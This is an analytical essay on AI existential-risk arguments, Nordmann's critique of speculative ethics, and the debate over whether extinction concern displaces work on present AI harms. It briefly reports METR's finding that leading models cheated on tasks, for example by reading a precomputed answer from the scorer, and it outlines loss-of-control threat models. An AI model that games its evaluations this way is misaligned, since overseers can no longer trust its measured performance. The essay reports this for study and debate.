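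They conclude that much of this literature is speculative and poorly argued. Many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable proportion connect loss of control with consciousness or sentience, and one stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Authors often move from AI to artificial general intelligence without a clear definition. The papers commonly give probabilities and dates. Several cite an expert survey that put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2061, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics.

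Some of these criticisms are more damaging than others. Anyone forecasting rapid growth should explain where the chips and electricity will come from. The objection about consciousness is weaker, because a system could be dangerous through skill at planning, persuasion or hacking without feeling anything, and some of the papers define the danger this way. The criticism of probabilities puts authors in a difficult position, because Nordmann objects when they don't show that the "if" is likely, while Bareis and colleagues object that numerical estimates create an "aura of perceived objectivity". They prefer arguments from strong premises about the material and political world. That is good advice, but policymakers choosing between risks still need some idea of how likely each one is.

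Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. It includes these questions:

- Does the evidence of progress come from games and benchmarks?
- Does the argument shift from AI to artificial general intelligence, and does it say how one would become the other?
- Does the author expect growth to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances?
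- Does the argument take account of economic, material and political conditions?
- Do the author or the author's organisation gain from drawing attention to AI?

The questions about growth and material conditions directly test the missing premise. The question about interests gives a reason to check a claim more carefully, but an interested party can still be right.

The review has important limits. It acknowledges that its two databases don't cover every scientific view and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The search also came before two years of rapid progress. Search terms like "rogue AI" favour papers with dramatic language, so the dramatic language the review found is partly a product of the search, which could easily have missed technical studies of how models misbehave. The review also describes how common each fault is with words like "many" and "almost no"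 instead of counts.

They conclude that AI existential risks are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. The review can't establish this, because it assesses the quality of arguments in a set of papers, and a badly argued claim can still be true. It does show that authors could publish in a peer-reviewed journal without supplying the premise Nordmann found missing.

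### Lazar's technological horizon

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that ethicists must look ahead because harm may occur before anyone can develop a remedy. Like Bareis and colleagues, he cites Nordmann's 2007 paper but not the commentary.

Lazar thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile when progress is rapid, discoveries can reach society quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some influence over them. He thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he admits that the speed of deployment is contentious. New technologies often spread slowly, but companies can send a new AI model to billions of people as a software update. He contrasts AI with nanotechnology, which ethicists could do little to influence beyond advising on whether research should go ahead, whereas the designers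 of an AI system can change how it behaves.

Lazar cites discriminatory algorithms as evidence that anticipation works, saying researchers reduced the harm by exposing the problem early. But several of his examples, such as racist photo labels and search results, involved products already in use. Nordmann would have approved of that research, so it is weak support for studying systems that don't exist yet. Lazar also doesn't measure how much harm there would have been without the research.

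To avoid unreliable predictions, Lazar limits anticipatory ethics to what he calls the technological horizon, the futures that we can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within it, ethicists ask what hazards and opportunities a plausible extension of today's systems would create. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks would probably give more power to the large platform companies that run them, though other forces could outweigh this tendency. Because Lazar still states the "if", he is not foreshortening the conditional.

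The difficult case is transformative AI, which Lazar defines as AI that rapidly changes almost every sector of society and has capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He suspects that it is within the horizon, and sees a non-trivial chance of it within a decade. He expects it to resemble existing systems in design and to come from the companies that lead the field now. He also expects society to be broadly similar when it arrives. This last assumption helps in anticipating the first effects of transformative AI, but helps less with later ones, because the technology would by definition soon change that society.

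In his essay, he does not defend every argument about extinction. He says much of the theory of existential risk is deterministic, because it infers the end of human life from the nature of superintelligence without considering the world people release it into.

### Nordmann's tests applied to AI

Climate change passed Nordmann's first test because concern about it did not assume a new capability or breakthrough. Human-level AI would have failed this test in 2007, when nobody knew how to write the software. Much of what was then missing now exists. Lazar describes how, by 2025, general-purpose models could produce almost any content that a talented person could. Some AI systems were also finding new results. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of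 Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. This result answers part of the complaint about games and benchmarks, because the system had no answer key to match. The result doesn't show equal ability in areas like politics or business, where success is harder to check than a proof.

There is also direct evidence of misconduct. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that several leading models cheated on its tasks. For example, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, the model wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already calculated. Such cheating shows a system pursuing a high score in a way that nobody wanted, though it is not an attempt to escape human control.

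AI passes Nordmann's funding test easily. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim beyond human-level AI, at superintelligence. Nordmann wanted ethicists to ask of such programmes, "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" A campaigner who opposes building superintelligence is asking that question. Lazar recommends a similar approach as the cautious way to discuss transformative AI. He argues, for instance, that a laboratory puts democracy at risk if it aims for safe superintelligence without considering how the public would control it.

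Loss of control and extinction remain conditional. For AI to cause extinction by escaping control, systems would have to surpass people in the abilities needed to gain and keep power, and pursue aims that conflict with human interests. People would have to fail to notice or correct this in time, and the result would have to be extinction rather than a lesser disaster. The growth in what AI can do is some evidence for the first step, and cheating is limited evidence for the second, but neither establishes the rest. Nordmann notes that in the climate case, the warming can be derived from conditions that people have created, using a physical model. There is no comparable model for deriving loss of control from an AI system's capabilities.

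Nordmann doesn't treat human extinction as fanciful in itself. He cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who observed that atomic weapons had made it possible at any time. But those weapons existed, whereas an AI system able to cause extinction by itself is still hypothetical.

Whether an argument about AI is speculative ethics therefore depends on how it treats these steps. Anyone who moves straight from rapid progress to approaching extinction is foreshortening the conditional. Researchers who test whether AI agents deceive their users, or whether people could still shut down a more capable system, are investigating whether the condition is likely to be fulfilled and how to prevent it. Nordmann praised this kind of investigation in the response to climate change. But AI researchers can't wait for the same kind of evidence, because nobody would survive an extinction to improve the forecasts.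 They have to rely on smaller failures and experiments, and argue about how far the results apply to more capable systems.

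## Does concern about AI extinction draw attention from present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A few weeks earlier, leading AI researchers and company heads had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quotes the editors' comparison of such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Nordmann and Rip had made similar complaints about nanoethics in 2009, writing that speculation used up scarce attention and benefited promoters.

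Many others made the claim that year. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had already urged a focus on the "problems of today". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several versions of the claim, including the suspicion that companies call for rules on future machines to avoid rules on the ones they sell. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Companies can evidently benefit from either position, so their interests don't show which one is right.

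Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight. They think it draws attention from present harms, and cite a finding that GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They think it also distracts from nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant infections, but they still want people to take existential risk seriously alongside these problems. They describe the harms in detail but do not measure any loss of attention. One survey they cite suggests that concern about present harms persisted. When *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists in 2023 about AI in science, 58% worried that it could entrench bias.

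Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder version of the claim in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. They accept that AI poses long-term risks but object to outsized attention to superintelligence. They say that treating imagined catastrophes as calculable diverts attention and resources from present harms. They also object that people first assign superintelligence some probability, then treat it as a fixed fact that all other policy must fit. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional, but neither they nor Jecker and colleagues cite him, so both groups seem to have reached the argument independently. At least one article does apply his critique of speculative nanoethics directly to AI, according to *Risks and Realities of Speculative Ethics*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI.

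### The argument premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalize the popular version of the distraction argument. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that, if it has them, it distracts from addressing present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

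| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has grown | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | They are prominent, but so are others | Their existing power and money explain it better | It could |
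| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians focus their bills on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

They also reject the premise that these effects lead to distraction, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They concede there could be "some" distraction, but conclude that the claim is largely unsupported.

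Some of their evidence is weak. To show that companies don't steer discussion towards the future, they mention that Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and inaccurate pictures. But a company that responds to an embarrassing failure may still prefer to talk to legislators about superintelligence. They also mention a complaint that OpenAI's agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which is evidence of secrecy but little evidence of what the company emphasised in public. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though this doesn't make the analysis wrong.

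A bigger problem is that the distraction claim could be true without any of these four effects. A philosopher who spends a year studying extinction cannot spend that year studying biased hiring software, even if no company gains from the work and no politician notices it. Nordmann and Rip make this version of the claim, which depends on what the philosopher would otherwise have done.

### A test for displacement

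Displacement is the share of the effort spent on one problem that would otherwise have gone to another. Work on a future risk is worth its cost in lost work on present harms when

p × F > d × N

Here p is the chance that the work matters, F is its value if it does, d is the displacement, and N is the value of the present-harm work that the same resources could have produced.

Suppose a foundation could pay a team to study how people can keep control of advanced AI. In this example, with invented numbers, the work has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing harm equal to 6 million deaths, so its expected value is preventing harm equal to 60 deaths. The same money could prevent harm equal to 100 deaths if the team worked on present AI systems instead.

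If all of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms (d = 1), the foundation gives up 100 to gain 60, and the project fails the test. At d = 0.6 the loss equals the gain. At d = 0.2 the foundation gives up only 20, so the project passes easily. At d = 0 the present-harm work loses nothing, though the money may still have come from another good cause.

The result also depends heavily on p. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the project would be worth 600 and pass even with complete displacement. If it were 1 in 100 million, the project would be worth 0.06 and fail unless displacement were almost zero. Two people who agree about d can therefore still disagree about the project if one thinks extinction is a real danger and the other thinks it is a fantasy.

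Price weighs a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity, so he holds, like Roache, that a severe enough outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could end the species. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside must meet a very high standard of proof, whereas Nordmann puts the burden on those who claim attention for a possible future. Price recognises that his principle could justify almost any precaution if someone claims a large enough disaster. He replies that AI is different because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

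Loi and colleagues reject this kind of calculation. They argue that the probabilities come from polls of experts about something that has never happened, and that in such a calculation even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations will outweigh any violation of rights today. The first point is a good reason to try a wide range of values for p. The second applies mainly to calculations that count all possible future people, and a person can fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive. But anyone who thinks rights should never be traded against other benefits will reject the test whatever the numbers are.

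### Public concern

Whether advocating for one issue takes attention from another is an empirical question, as Lazar says in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The answer may differ for public concern, news coverage, research money and legislators' time.

The best evidence is about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

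Reading headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, participants who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the p-value in that experiment suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

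This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short run. But participants can rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation has to divide a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they judge distraction by the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

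*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, goes further and argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. If one worry about AI strengthens another, work on extinction helps work on present harms instead of displacing it. The first experiment gives a hint of this, since headlines about existential threats also raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.12 points and was not significant after correction.

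### News coverage and online interest

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage in 27 countries and found that societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and content safety. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of environmental ones. So little coverage can't have displaced a large share of the rest, which limits how serious the distraction could be. The distraction could still matter for subjects such as AI's environmental damage, which got even less coverage. The ranking also doesn't show which stories reached the front page or which ministers read.

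Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from Erich Grunewald, who in December 2023 compared data on policy, Google searches, social media followers, funding and environmentalism. He works on AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people who worry about extinction. He judged that the data gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim, though none of it was conclusive by itself.

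Grunewald's search data cover the months before and after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" by 1.0. Interest in AI as a whole was growing, so he also estimated the separate effect of interest in existential risk. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with fewer searches for copyright (−0.3) and slightly fewer for AI ethics (−0.1), but with more for the Algorithmic Justice League (+0.3), which campaigns against biased AI. These estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unlikely.

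Several critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. Perhaps the argument over extinction gave them more chances to speak, since journalists covering it needed someone who disagreed. That attention would have gone to the critics, and only indirectly to the harms they study.

### Research money

Organisations that work on present harms continued to receive grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

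These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but the grants might have grown faster without the extinction debate. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect priorities from before the debate.

Loi and colleagues point to large sums for AI safety research, including $336 million directed by the foundation Open Philanthropy. These sums show that the field is well funded, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on biased algorithms. Open Philanthropy has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and also supports work on global poverty. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone who accepts the movement's reasoning would buy "anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If the donors would otherwise have bought nets,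 AI safety funding may take almost nothing from work on present AI harms, but people at risk of malaria lose a great deal.

Environmentalism is a comparable case, since people have worried about climate change, a long-term danger, for decades. Some have wondered whether this concern drew attention from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Over the last three decades, air pollution's share of deaths has fallen in rich countries but not in poor ones. Grunewald draws no firm conclusion from this, since pollution might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about the climate.

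### Legislators' time

President Biden's executive order on AI is evidence that concern about extinction does not draw attention from present harms. It was issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, fits the claim of distraction better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. An international meeting can reasonably concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but dividing the work this way succeeds only if the other processes deal with the rest.

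Loi and colleagues describe one way concern about extinction could shape a legislature's agenda. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that people worried about existential risk had access to an important office, but not what the senators would otherwise have discussed. In the second half of 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

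### Present harms crowding out catastrophic risk

Concern about present harms could also draw attention from extinction risk. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues use this as evidence that politicians have not forgotten present harms. Someone worried about extinction could equally see it as a sign that present harms take priority when the two compete. Neither reading is secure, because Newsom gave other reasons for the veto, saying that the bill could burden companies and hinder innovation, and that it overlooked risks from smaller, specialised models.

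Campaigners may also have practical reasons to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that messages about existential risk have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign on these subjects might win support for laws that reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction, or it might win laws on chatbots for children that do nothing about loss of control.

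Price warns against ignoring either kind of risk and recommends a coordinated approach, partly because money and time are limited. When the University of Zurich announced the survey results, Gilardi similarly said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article in *Time*, that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

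The division between extinction risk and present harms may be misleading. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that people use "long-term" both for much more advanced systems and for effects far in the future, and so overlook the lasting effects of AI that already exists. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) looks for ways such systems could add to existential risks from other sources. Loi and colleagues suggest one possible chain of events, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments stop cooperating and nobody can respond to a catastrophe.

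Some work could plausibly reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction. Independent audits and liability rules, for example, might catch a discriminatory system as well as a dangerous one. But Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but may do little to prevent extinction. Loi and colleagues doubt that cooperation can last while one side treats extinction as categorically more important. A funder who holds that view has reason to pay for shared work only while it remains the best way to prevent extinction.
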